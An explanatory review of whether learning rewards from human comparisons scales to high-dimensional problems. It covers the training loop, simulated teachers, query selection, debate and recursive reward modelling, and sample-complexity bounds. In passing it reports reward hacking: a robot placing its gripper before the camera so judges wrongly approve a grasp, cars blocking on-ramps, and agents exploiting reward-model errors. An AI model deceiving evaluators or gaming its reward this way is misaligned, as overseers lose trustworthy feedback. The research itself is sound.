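# Whether Learning Rewards from Human Preferences Scales to High-Dimensional Problems

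## Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in a setting such as a video game or a simulated robot body, and after every step it receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule (usually a neural network) by which it chooses actions, to increase the return, the sum of these rewards. The reward function is the formula that produces the rewards. It in effect defines the task, because training produces more of whatever it rewards. In chess the formula is simple, one point for a win. For many other tasks nobody knows how to write it, although most people would recognise a good performance on sight. In preference-based reward learning, people compare two pieces of behaviour and say which is better, and a program fits a reward function to their answers.

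### Why hand-written rewards fail

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes two ways of training Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip. In one, researchers spent two hours writing a reward. They multiplied the speed of backward roll by one plus small bonuses for height, joint effort and backward sliding, with weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. The idea of a backflip doesn't determine weights like these. The robot did flip, but less elegantly than one trained on about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

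Designing a reward for handling objects is harder. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, use the example of a robot that should open a door. A reward given only when the door opens provides almost nothing to learn from, because early attempts hardly ever succeed. A richer reward, with terms for the door's angle and the distance to the handle, forces the designer to decide how much weight each term gets, and agents often find ways to score well on such formulas without doing the task. It is hard to see what terms would define a good summary of a text. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, list summarising texts and whole books among the hard tasks for which researchers had already used preferences.

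In practice, designers adjust reward functions by hand. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a survey of self-driving research, reports that all eight teams who described their process had written a simple weighted sum and then changed it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This can work well enough in the situations the designer had in mind. But when the agent encounters a new kind of terrain, the same formula can reward something nobody wanted, as Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues point out in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017).

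### The training loop

Most later work follows the procedure that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out. It runs as a loop:

1. The policy acts, and the program stores what happened. At the start the policy is random, so most of this is flailing.
2. The program cuts short segments out of these runs, one to two seconds long in the 2017 work, and shows a person two of them side by side.
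3. The person picks the better segment, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell". A tie counts half for each side, and the program throws the "can't tell" cases away.
4. An optimiser adjusts the reward model, a second neural network that scores behaviour, to fit all the answers so far.
5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the reward model's scores. The changed policy behaves in new ways, and the loop goes back to the first step.

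The last two steps save human effort because the reward model, once fitted, can score any amount of behaviour that no person watches. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's activity.

Fitting the model requires some assumption about how rewards turn into choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons and closely related to the Elo ratings of chess players. Write R(A) for the return of segment A, that is, the reward model's scores summed over its steps. Then

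P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

If A has a return of 2 and B has a return of 1, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the chance that the person prefers A is 1/1.37, or about 73%. Returns of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, because the formula uses only the difference. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and a difference of 0 gives 50%.

The optimiser then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. If the person picks A in the example, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the person picks B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and the correction to the two returns is about 2.7 times as large. Surprising answers therefore change the model most, which is sensible unless the person chose by mistake. To limit the harm from mistakes, Christiano and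 colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the model never predicts a choice with more than 95% confidence. They also trained several reward models on resampled answers and averaged them.

The answer to one comparison carries at most one bit of information, and less when the outcome is fairly predictable (0.84 bits at odds of 73 to 27). That is very little information for fitting a neural network, which is why there is concern about whether the method scales to high-dimensional problems.

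### Three meanings of "high-dimensional"

The phrase covers three different things, and a problem can be large in one respect and small in another.

The *observations* can be large. In the 2017 Atari experiments, the reward model received four stacked images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Observations from a simulated robot contain far fewer numbers, mostly joint angles and velocities. A language model's reward depends on the whole prompt and reply.

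The *reward function* may have many parameters. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, began with a driving reward made of four hand-written features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading straight and avoiding collisions. Only the four weights were unknown, and each of the 15 participants answered 100 comparisons, or 25 per weight. By contrast, Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 answers to fit an Atari reward model that had more than 60,000 weights, judging by the sizes of its layers.

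That fit worked despite the number of parameters, so parameter count cannot be the right measure of difficulty. A better candidate is the effective dimension, the number of independent quantities that the comparisons must determine, which may be far smaller. In the 2017 robot tasks, for example, Christiano and colleagues note that the true rewards were all polynomials of at most second degree in the robot's measurements, and that a much simpler model would have been enough. They used a neural network so that the same method could also be applied to tasks like the backflip.

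Finally, the *space of possible behaviours* is enormous in almost every problem. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), the agent has 18 actions and a segment lasts 25 steps, which makes about 2 × 10^31 possible action sequences from a single starting point. People can compare only a tiny fraction of these, and no sensible policy would produce most of them. But training searches the space for whatever scores highest, so errors in the reward model matter most for the behaviours it scores highly. People therefore have to keep comparing new behaviour as the agent trains. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, one agent in the game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies.

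### The founding experiment

Before 2017, systems that learned from comparisons used a handful of hand-written features or worked in very small environments. That year, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind were the first to show that comparisons could train deep neural networks with a manageable amount of human time. Their experiment remains the reference point, though its networks are tiny by present standards. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) applies preference learning to language models with nine billion parameters, using 200,000 training prompts.

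The experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. The agent had no access to the true reward or the game score. Contractors made the comparisons using a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and each comparison took them three to five seconds.

On the robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Training with 1,400 comparisons answered by a program using the true reward worked slightly better than training on the true reward directly, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit earlier, for behaviour that usually leads to success. Human answers were between half as efficient and equally as efficient as the program's, except on Ant, a four-legged walker, where they were clearly better.

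Results on Atari were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents improved on most games but usually did worse than agents that could see the score. In Enduro, a driving game, human judges gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and the agent beat the comparable agent trained on the score. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) say in *Learning through human feedback* that the system failed to work at all in a couple of games, and that the number of comparisons, several hundred to several thousand per task, would have to come down for real-world use.

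The behaviours for which no reward existed were the more interesting part:

| Behaviour | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Hopper performs repeated backflips | 900 |
| Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, moves forward on one leg | 800 |
| Enduro car keeps level with other cars | about 1,300 |

There are three reasons to discount these results somewhat. Each curve for human feedback comes from a single run. The researchers answered the comparisons for the new behaviours themselves, as one of them did for two of the robot tasks. The contractors' instructions were also rather explicit. For Hopper, they were told to prefer the robot whose centre moved further right and to break near-ties by height, which is close to stating the reward function in English. Comparisons made this way test whether a network can learn a known criterion from them, which was the open question then. They provide less evidence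 about tasks where the judges must work out for themselves what "better" means.

### Simulated teachers

Christiano and colleagues used program-generated answers as a side comparison, but robotics researchers soon came to rely mainly on such answers. A simulated teacher has access to the true reward, adds it up over each segment and picks the segment with the larger total.

Researchers simulate human answers for practical reasons. Lee and colleagues call real human input "prohibitive" for benchmarking. Some of their settings use 10,000 comparisons per run, and they repeat each setting ten times, so one data point would require 100,000 human answers, or about 110 hours at four seconds each. A known reward also gives experimenters a standard to grade results against, which they lack with real people because a person's true reward function is unknown. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback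 Types* (2025) adds reproducibility and access to larger environments as reasons.

A simulated teacher that never errs doesn't represent a person well, so the B-Pref benchmark of Lee and colleagues provides six different ones. All six use the same Bradley–Terry choice formula with adjustable settings, and each differs from a perfect teacher in only one way.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
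| Oracle | Always picks the segment with the higher true return |
| Stoc | Picks at random, with Bradley–Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | Answers like Oracle, then flips 10% of the answers |
| Skip | Declines to answer when both segments earn too little |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the returns are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it |

Lee and colleagues ran two leading algorithms against these teachers on two walking and two manipulation tasks. Both did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal but often badly with Stoc and Mistake, so wrong answers hurt much more than missing ones. On a four-legged walking task, the teachers that could skip or declare ties were more useful than the one that always gave a strict and correct answer. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) found that a standard method pressed a button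 successfully in 16% of attempts when the simulated teacher flipped 10% of its answers, and in 2% when it flipped 15%. An agent trained on the true reward always succeeded.

Tests with simulated teachers can show whether an algorithm recovers a known reward from a given number of answers, and they help locate failures. Ibarz and colleagues list four things that can go wrong: the reward model fits the data badly, the agent fails to maximise it, the judge gives wrong labels, or the judge wants something other than the official score. A perfect simulated teacher rules out the last two, so any remaining failure comes from the algorithm. B-Pref uses only body measurements and frequent rewards, not images, so it provides little evidence about high-dimensional observations.

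Simulated teachers can't establish that people would have given the same answers. They usually judge a segment by its summed reward. The fitted model assumes people do the same, and there are good reasons to doubt that. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that human choices fit better with regret, meaning how far a segment's decisions fall short of the best available ones, than with summed reward. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, suspected that people weigh a few striking moments more heavily than the rest. They built a reward model that can do the same and trained it on real human answers. On a set of maze tasks, agents trained with this model averaged 49 points, compared with 20 for the standard kind of reward model and 59 for the task's own reward. There would be no reason to expect that gap in an experiment whose simulated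 teacher summed the reward.

The effect of replacing human answers with simulated ones varies. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two on seven datasets and reports similar average scores, 78.6 with simulated answers and 75.5 with human ones, though on one walking dataset the score was 108 with simulated answers and 91 with human ones. In Ibarz and colleagues' Atari games, human answers mostly did about as well as simulated ones, but were clearly worse in three games and better in one. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports that a rival method did much worse with simulated teachers than with people, and concludes that the two are not interchangeable.

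Recent robot papers still rely on simulated labellers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses a scripted labeller and corrupts 16% or 28% of its answers, and the main experiments of *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) use only perfect synthetic answers. When people do the labelling, the conditions tend to be favourable. In *LEMUR* (2026), the researchers judged 200 comparisons each. Cao and colleagues recruited five volunteers for 400 comparisons on one task and displayed each segment's cumulative reward above it as a guide.

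Language-model research also uses simulated teachers. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* scores two replies with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large Google model, and trained on real human feedback, then picks one at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities. The argument for this teacher is that it is much larger than the models in training, so its preferences are too complex for them to copy easily. That reasonably answers the objection that simulated preferences are too simple, but not the other objection, because the choices still follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

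Whether the method scales depends on both how many comparisons people can provide and how good their judgments are. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person provides a few hundred bits of information per hour, while Hejna and Sadigh cite 25,000 comparisons for teaching a simulated robot to open one drawer. Quality matters too, because people can be misled. OpenAI described a robot that learned to put its gripper between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the human judges approved. More judgments like these would only have made the reward model more confident in the error. Experiments with simulated teachers mainly address whether there are enough comparisons, so evidence about the quality of human judgments has to come from people.

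## Five answers to whether the method scales

Everyone in this debate accepts that a single comparison provides very little information. They disagree about whether the most important shortage is of good questions, prior knowledge, competent judges, decent initial rewards, or evidence about the behaviour that training will eventually produce.

### Ask better questions

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that people struggle to demonstrate some behaviours or put numbers on them, such as an aggressive driving manoeuvre or the motion of a many-jointed arm. People can still compare these behaviours, so the task is to learn as much as possible from each comparison.

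Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from the centre of the lane. Each possible set of weights is a point in a space, and each answer counts against the points that would have predicted the opposite choice. A question with a predictable answer removes almost none of the space, while one that splits the remaining space evenly removes half of it whichever way the person answers. Twenty such even splits, answered without error, would leave about a millionth of the space. Sadigh and colleagues select each pair of behaviours to remove as much volume as possible, and they prove a bound on the number of rounds this takes. On this view, the number of questions needed to learn a reward function depends heavily on how they are chosen. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, adds that a robot without demonstrations to start from could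 need enormous amounts of data if the questions were not deliberately chosen.

An obvious worry is that questions chosen for their unpredictable answers will be hard for people as well. The volume criterion offers no protection here, because two identical clips produce a perfectly unpredictable answer. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, replace it with information gain:

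information gain = uncertainty about the answer − uncertainty that would remain if the robot already knew the person's reward

The subtracted term measures the person's own indecision. For two identical clips, both terms equal one bit, so the gain is zero and the program tries a different question. The gain approaches one bit when the robot cannot predict the choice but the person would find it easy. The same calculation indicates when another question is no longer worth asking.

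*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, from Google DeepMind's Efficient Agent Team, applies the idea to language models. For each prompt, the program generates sixteen replies and requests a comparison of the pair on which an ensemble of 100 small networks disagrees most. If the prompt asks for the sentiment of a passage, the program would ask for a comparison of "positive" and "neutral" rather than "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The team reports matching a standard method's results with a tenth of the comparisons, though it credits continuous updating of the models as well as the choice of comparisons.

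In the thesis, Bıyık also acknowledges that choosing questions this way requires a probability distribution over all the rewards the person might have, which is hard to maintain when the reward has many parameters. Bıyık therefore mostly uses simple formulas for the reward. When those are too rigid, Bıyık uses Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that don't fix the formula in advance. The DeepMind team avoids this problem by attaching its ensemble to the top of a large language model and tracking uncertainty only in the ensemble.

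### Bring knowledge from elsewhere

Dorsa Sadigh, the first author of the 2017 paper, later co-wrote the main case against relying on its method. Hejna and Sadigh argue that methods for choosing questions work only with very simple rewards, usually weighted sums of hand-written features, which cannot express what a robot should do with a drawer or a block. Neural networks can express this, but they need thousands of answers. Hejna and Sadigh also say that, in practice, choosing questions carefully is not much more efficient than picking them at random. For this they cite two studies of supervised learning, one of them about answering questions on images, which are only indirect evidence about robot rewards.

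Hejna and Sadigh reuse data from earlier tasks instead of learning each task from scratch. A robot that has opened windows and drawers, for example, already has data relevant to opening doors. If the rewards for the earlier tasks are known, a program can label any number of comparisons without human input. Pretraining then uses meta-learning to search for network weights that can fit any of the earlier tasks after a few small adjustments. Adjusting them to a new task should take only a handful of human answers. Hejna and Sadigh report cutting the number of comparisons about twentyfold.

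They call this both the "opposite" of query selection and "orthogonal" to it. "Orthogonal" seems more accurate, since their system still picks its questions by ensemble disagreement.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, raise a similar possibility for more general systems. An agent that has learned to do broad real-world tasks may have had to learn concepts such as fairness and cooperation along the way. People would then only have to convey what they want in terms of those concepts, which could take much less feedback than teaching the concepts too. One reason for doubt, they add, is that a system that doesn't generalise as people do may find solutions nobody expected or wanted. Language-model researchers already depend on some version of this transfer. The reward model in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* starts as a copy of a pretrained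 language model with a new output layer, so even the most impressive case for choosing questions well relies on a great deal of knowledge from pretraining.

### Help the judges

All of this assumes that the person can answer the question. Leike and colleagues, then mostly at DeepMind, base their research programme on the assumptions that a model can learn what users intend accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. For example, someone who can't do a backflip can still train a robot to do one.

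Even if the second assumption holds, evaluation may still be too hard for an unaided person. Leike and colleagues give the examples of machine code, corporate computer networks and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem. Choosing the questions more cleverly will not help if the judges are guessing.

They propose recursive reward modelling, in which people first train an agent on a task they can judge. That agent helps them judge a harder task, the agent trained on that task helps them judge a still harder one, and so on. Suppose the task is to write a fantasy novel. Reading a whole novel for every comparison would take far too long, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. People train each helper with a reward model too.

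This can work only if the helper's task is simpler and narrower than the one it helps to judge. The helpers also have to cover everything that matters. If none of them looks at the pacing, for example, the novelist may do anything with it. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes grow from one level to the next or training can damp them. They say explicitly that they offer a research direction and not a plan that is sure to succeed.

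*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a different kind of help, in which two agents give competing answers and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which agent said the most true and useful things. In the paper's example, one agent recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to have thought of passports, and only has to assess the point on which the argument ends.

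The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game. If that holds, honesty is the best strategy, and people could supervise agents far more capable than themselves. Irving and colleagues support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, in which perfect debaters let a limited judge settle many more problems than the judge could check alone, but they consider it an empirical question whether the claim holds for human judges. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original analysis also assumed the honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. Their newer protocols reduce this to a polynomial number.

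Both proposals keep preference learning but change what people judge. Since human time is scarce, Irving and colleagues would train a reward model to predict people's verdicts on debates and let it judge most debates. They expect this model to need less data than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. The Efficient Agent Team, whose results favour asking people better questions, also expects comparisons of complex replies to become too hard for people and names debate as one remedy.

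### Start from an imperfect reward

Learning the entire reward from comparisons looks wasteful if a designer could have written most of it down. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use the example of a traffic system rewarded for average speed. That is a sensible goal until the cars learn to block the on-ramps. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the designer's formula and uses comparisons only to learn what to add to it:

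repaired reward = hand-written reward + learned correction

If the formula misleads in only a few situations, the correction can be zero nearly everywhere. The answers may then have to determine far fewer quantities than a full reward would require, making the effective dimension smaller. The method also looks for mistakes where they are likely to show, mainly by comparing what a policy trained on the current formula does with what a reference policy does, such as one used previously. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues are sceptical of relying on uncertainty to choose questions, because the guarantees for such methods require restrictive assumptions and results in complex problems have been mixed.

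Any reward can be written as any formula plus some correction, so writing it this way does not by itself make the reward easier to learn. It helps when the formula is already mostly right, which is plausible for traffic but much less so for summarising a text.

Learning can also start from a demonstration. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) describe comparisons as "more accurate but less informative" than demonstrations. Demonstrations are inaccurate partly because robot arms are awkward to steer by hand, and partly because people do not always want to be imitated. Passengers, for example, tend to want a self-driving car to drive less aggressively than they do. But even a clumsy demonstration shows roughly what the person wants. Comparisons are slow to narrow the possible rewards to that rough region, but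 good at searching within it. Their method, DemPref, therefore uses demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. It is more limited in the rewards it can learn, because it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

### Distrust a good fit

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, find that a reward model can predict people's choices almost perfectly, including choices outside its training data, and still produce terrible behaviour when a policy is trained on it. They call this reward misidentification.

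One of their examples is a robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. In nearly all the recorded attempts, the spoon approaches from in front of the face. The correct reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but a model can fit the answers about equally well using the signed difference in position, because the two rarely differ on the recorded attempts. The signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth, so a policy trained on it learns to favor positions behind the patient's head over the mouth.

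Neither more comparisons of the same kind nor a test on held-out comparisons would expose this error, because both would contain hardly any spoons behind heads. Tien and colleagues found the problem even with more than 50,000 comparisons. Optimisation makes the error worse by steering the policy towards the behaviour that nobody was asked about.

Defenders of well-chosen questions can reply that one comparison showing the spoon behind the head would correct this mistake, and that repeatedly asking people about the policy's latest behaviour should eventually produce one. Tien and colleagues partly agree, since they recommend wider coverage and interactive querying. Their evidence therefore counts most strongly against collecting a large fixed set of answers and trusting the accuracy score. It is less clear how many such corrections a large problem would need, or whether people would recognise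 every mistake. Leike and colleagues are broadly optimistic, but they say the approach's greatest weakness may be that agents exploit errors in the reward model.

### How far the answers combine

As engineering, the proposals are mostly compatible. DemPref selects its questions actively, and Preference-Based Reward Repair can fall back on uncertainty when its usual comparisons are not informative enough. Leike and colleagues name five obstacles to scaling, and no single remedy covers them:

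- the amount of feedback required
- the reward model's accuracy on behaviour unlike its training data
- agents that exploit errors in the reward
- outcomes too harmful to allow even once
- agents that fail to learn what a correct reward asks of them

They suggest addressing the amount of feedback needed by choosing questions based on uncertainty and by using existing data, such as the large stock of human video and prose. They suggest addressing errors that the agent exploits by, among other things, continuing feedback throughout training.

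But the remedies can interfere with each other. Hejna and Sadigh found that the pairs their ensemble disagreed about most strongly often looked identical to people, so they let people skip questions and included more randomly chosen pairs. They also note that pretraining can keep a reward model too close to what it learned before. Whether a designer with a fixed budget should spend it on more answers, better questions, pretraining on earlier tasks or help for the judges depends on facts the authors disagree about.

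### The points in dispute

1. *How large is the effective dimension?* Sadigh and colleagues keep it small by supplying the features, Hejna and Sadigh hope that related tasks share most of their structure, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues hope that a formula's errors are few. If the answers have to fix thousands of independent quantities, a few hundred bits cannot do it, however well somebody chooses the questions.

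2. *How much does choosing the questions gain over asking at random?* Hejna and Sadigh expect little. The Efficient Agent Team reports large savings, but part of them comes from updating the models continuously.

3. *How often do people err, and on which questions?* Random mistakes only raise the number of answers required. Systematic ones teach the wrong reward. Mistakes that cluster on close pairs are a particular problem for any method that seeks out close pairs.

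4. *Does the reward survive optimisation?* Accuracy on held-out choices cannot settle this. The test is to train a policy on the reward and look at what it does, and then to see whether further comparisons repair the faults faster than training finds new ones.

5. *Do AI judges preserve what people want?* Recursive reward modelling needs errors to stay bounded from one helper to the next, and debate needs lies to be easier to expose than to tell. If a helper leaves out something that people care about, their answers may be consistent, confident and wrong.

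## How the number of comparisons grows with dimension

Counting bits gives the smallest number of answers that could possibly be enough. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d features and every weight has to be right to one part in 20. Each weight then has 20 distinguishable values, which makes 20^d possible rewards. A series of n answers to either-or questions can turn out in at most 2^n ways, so to tell all the rewards apart, n must be at least

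log2(20^d) = d × log2(20) ≈ 4.3 × d

For 10 weights this is about 43 answers, and for 1,000 weights about 4,300. So few answers are enough only if the judge never makes a mistake and every question splits the remaining rewards in half.

Suppose instead that the judge picks the better option 75% of the time. The uncertainty in a 75:25 choice is 0.81 bits, so each answer provides only the remaining 0.19 bits. The minimum rises to about 229 answers for 10 weights and 22,900 for 1,000. At four seconds per answer, that is 15 minutes of work for 10 weights and 25 hours for 1,000, which a company can pay for. For 60,000 weights, roughly the size of the 2017 Atari reward model, the minimum is 1.4 million answers, which would take about 1,500 hours.

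The 5,500 answers per game in that experiment could have determined at most about 1,270 quantities to a precision of one part in 20 if all the answers were correct, and about 240 if 75% were correct. The answers therefore left most of the network's weights undetermined, but the training still mostly worked.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models judges who respond to a smaller reward difference when they pay less attention. When rewards are close, the information in an answer is proportional to the square of attention, so 1,000 answers given with full attention provide about as much information as 16,000 given with a quarter of it. A model that ignores attention will also misinterpret careless answers, because random answers from an inattentive judge look the same as answers about two equally good options.

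Asking for a ranking can provide more information per question than asking for a single comparison. Four options can be ranked in 24 ways, so a ranking of them can provide up to 4.6 bits. OpenAI collected rankings for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model, and split them into pairs for training. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that training on such pairs recovers the reward, but that fitting each ranking whole is more efficient with enough data.

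### The rate for linear rewards

The bit count underestimates how many comparisons a precise estimate needs because it uses the same error rate for every question. Under the Bradley–Terry model, errors are concentrated on close pairs, and a precise estimate depends on those pairs. If two options differ in reward by 0.1, the better one wins 52.5% of the time. Distinguishing that from a coin toss with 95% confidence takes about 1,500 answers to that one question. At a difference of 0.05, it takes four times as many.

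Statisticians therefore ask how fast the error shrinks as answers accumulate. The usual measure is

squared error = average over all comparisons of (predicted reward difference − true reward difference)²

and the best possible rate is the smallest error that any method can guarantee, whatever the true weights happen to be. For a linear reward with d weights and n comparisons, it is of order d/n, meaning some constant times d/n. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved this for d items that each have their own score, with upper and lower bounds that match up to a constant. Zhu and colleagues work with features instead, and their results also cover comparisons of whole runs, where the features add up over the steps.

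The rate arises because each of the n answers contains independent random noise, and a formula with d adjustable weights can fit that noise in d independent directions. About d/n of the noise therefore ends up in the estimated reward. A better method cannot avoid this error, because many sets of weights differ by about that much yet produce nearly the same answers.

With ten times as many features, reaching the same accuracy takes ten times as many comparisons. Halving the typical error takes four times as many comparisons, rather than the one extra answer per weight expected from the bit count.

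Shah and colleagues show that the error scales with d and n in the same way whether people give numerical scores or choose between two options, so the scaling does not come from each choice giving only one bit of information. Only the constant differs, and which method is better depends on how noisy people are at scoring and at comparing.

### When only a few features matter

Someone choosing a phone may care about the price, camera and interface but not the place of manufacture. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) use this example in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* to motivate a sparse reward, in which only k of the d weights are nonzero and it is not known in advance which k. They prove that, with n comparisons, sparsity lowers the best possible squared error from order d/n to order k·log(d/k)/n.

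The logarithm comes from having to find the right features. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose the ten, so identifying the right set takes 78 bits. Specifying their weights to one part in 20 takes another 43. The total is 121 bits, compared with 4,300 for a reward that uses all 1,000 features. In the statistical rate, 1,000 is replaced by 10 × ln(100), or about 46, which is roughly 22 times smaller. Adding irrelevant features also has much less effect. Going from 1,000 features to a million, with k still 10, multiplies the ordinary rate by 1,000 but the sparse rate by only 2.5.

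Reaching the best rate directly would mean fitting a reward for every one of those 10^23 sets. The practical substitute adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most of them to zero. How well it works depends on the features:

| Method | Order of squared error | d = 1,000, k = 10 | At n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | d/n | 1,000/n | 0.1 |
| Trying every set of k features | k·ln(d/k)/n | 46/n | 0.005 |
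| Penalty, relevant features distinguishable | k·ln(d)/n | 69/n | 0.007 |
| Penalty, no such condition | √(k·ln(d)/n) | √(69/n) | 0.08 |

The last column sets every constant to 1, which makes the guarantees look better than they are. For Bradley–Terry answers and rewards of modest size, the constants that Yao and colleagues give multiply the guarantee in the second row by nearly 1,300. Such guarantees are a poor basis for planning a query budget, though real performance is usually much better than they imply. The rates are useful for comparing problems. They also show that most of the benefit of sparsity may disappear if features are near copies of each other.

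The theorem assumes that the features are known and fixed, and that the reward is sparse in those features. The first assumption means that all the difficult nonlinear work happens before any comparison is made. The second depends on the choice of features. If a reward uses one of 1,000 features and we replace those features with 1,000 mixtures of them, the same reward will generally use all 1,000 mixtures.

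For a language model, the features are the numbers in its last internal layer. Yao and colleagues tested whether rewards are sparse in these features, using two public sets of human preferences and Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta with 2,048 features. The penalty raised accuracy on held-out choices by at least 3% when they froze the model and trained only the 2,048 final weights, and by 0.9% when they trained the whole model. The smaller gain makes sense, since training the whole model can change the features themselves, which makes selecting among them less important.

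The number of features kept is more informative. On one dataset, the fit kept about 92 of the 2,048 features (4.5%) with 800 comparisons and about 154 (7.5%) with 3,200. The other dataset gave almost the same figures. If the true reward used a fixed 92 features, the count should have levelled off there. But Yao and colleagues also halved the penalty as the data quadrupled, as their theory recommends, and a weaker penalty by itself lets in more features. So although the experiment shows that sparse fits predict better with little data, it doesn't show how many features people's preferences depend on. If they depended on 154, the theoretical saving would be about fivefold.

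Structures other than sparsity could also help. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no reward function can reproduce that. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes such preferences with a table that has an entry for every pair of features. With 1,000 features, the table has 499,500 independent entries. If it has the lowest possible rank, meaning that a single pair of hidden factors generates all the entries, about 2,000 numbers determine it. One of the paper's guarantees depends on the rank and not explicitly on the dimension d, but it also depends on how well the available options cover the features, which can itself depend on d. The paper assumes, as Yao and colleagues do, that the features are known.

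### Lopsided pairs

The constant in front of d/n depends on how far apart rewards can be, and it can be very large. The slope of the Bradley–Terry curve is highest, at 0.25, when two options have equal rewards, and falls to 0.0066 when their rewards differ by 5.

If one reply's reward is 5 higher than a poor reply's and another's is 6 higher, the first loses to the poor reply about once in 149 comparisons and the second about once in 404. A judge would need hundreds of these comparisons to notice any difference between the two good replies. If the judge compares them directly, the better one wins 73% of the time.

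Zhu and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error that is proportional to d/(γ²n), where γ is the slope of the curve at the largest reward their assumptions allow. Reducing the slope from 0.25 to 0.0066 therefore multiplies the comparisons required by about 1,400. Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error is unbounded if the range of rewards has no limit. Large ranges are not unusual. If a mathematics question has one correct answer, a correct reply should beat a wrong one nearly every time, which implies a large difference in reward.

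*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that every earlier bound for learning from fresh comparisons during training grew exponentially with R_max, the difference between the highest and lowest reward. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) had left open whether any algorithm could avoid this exponential growth.

They trace the problem to where the second option comes from. Many systems compare a reply from the current policy with one from the starting model. Once the policy has improved, its replies win almost every time whether they are good or excellent, and the answers stop teaching it anything. Nobody would measure a grandmaster's strength by arranging games against beginners. Their algorithm replaces the beginner in stages:

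1. The starting policy acts as the sampler, which supplies the second option in every comparison.
2. A new policy trains for a set number of rounds. In each round it supplies one reply, the sampler supplies the other, and the judge picks.
3. The trained policy becomes the sampler for the next stage. The whole procedure takes about R_max stages.

When the sampler is much worse than the best policy, the best reply would almost always beat the sampler's. Training brings the new policy close to that win rate, which requires its reward to exceed the sampler's by some constant amount. After about R_max such steps, the sampler is nearly as good as the best policy, and comparisons then fall on the steep part of the curve. Chen and colleagues prove that if a reply's reward is at most 1 higher than the sampler's, its shortfall in reward is at most 20 × R_max times its shortfall in win rate. This factor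 grows linearly with R_max, whereas the old one grew exponentially.

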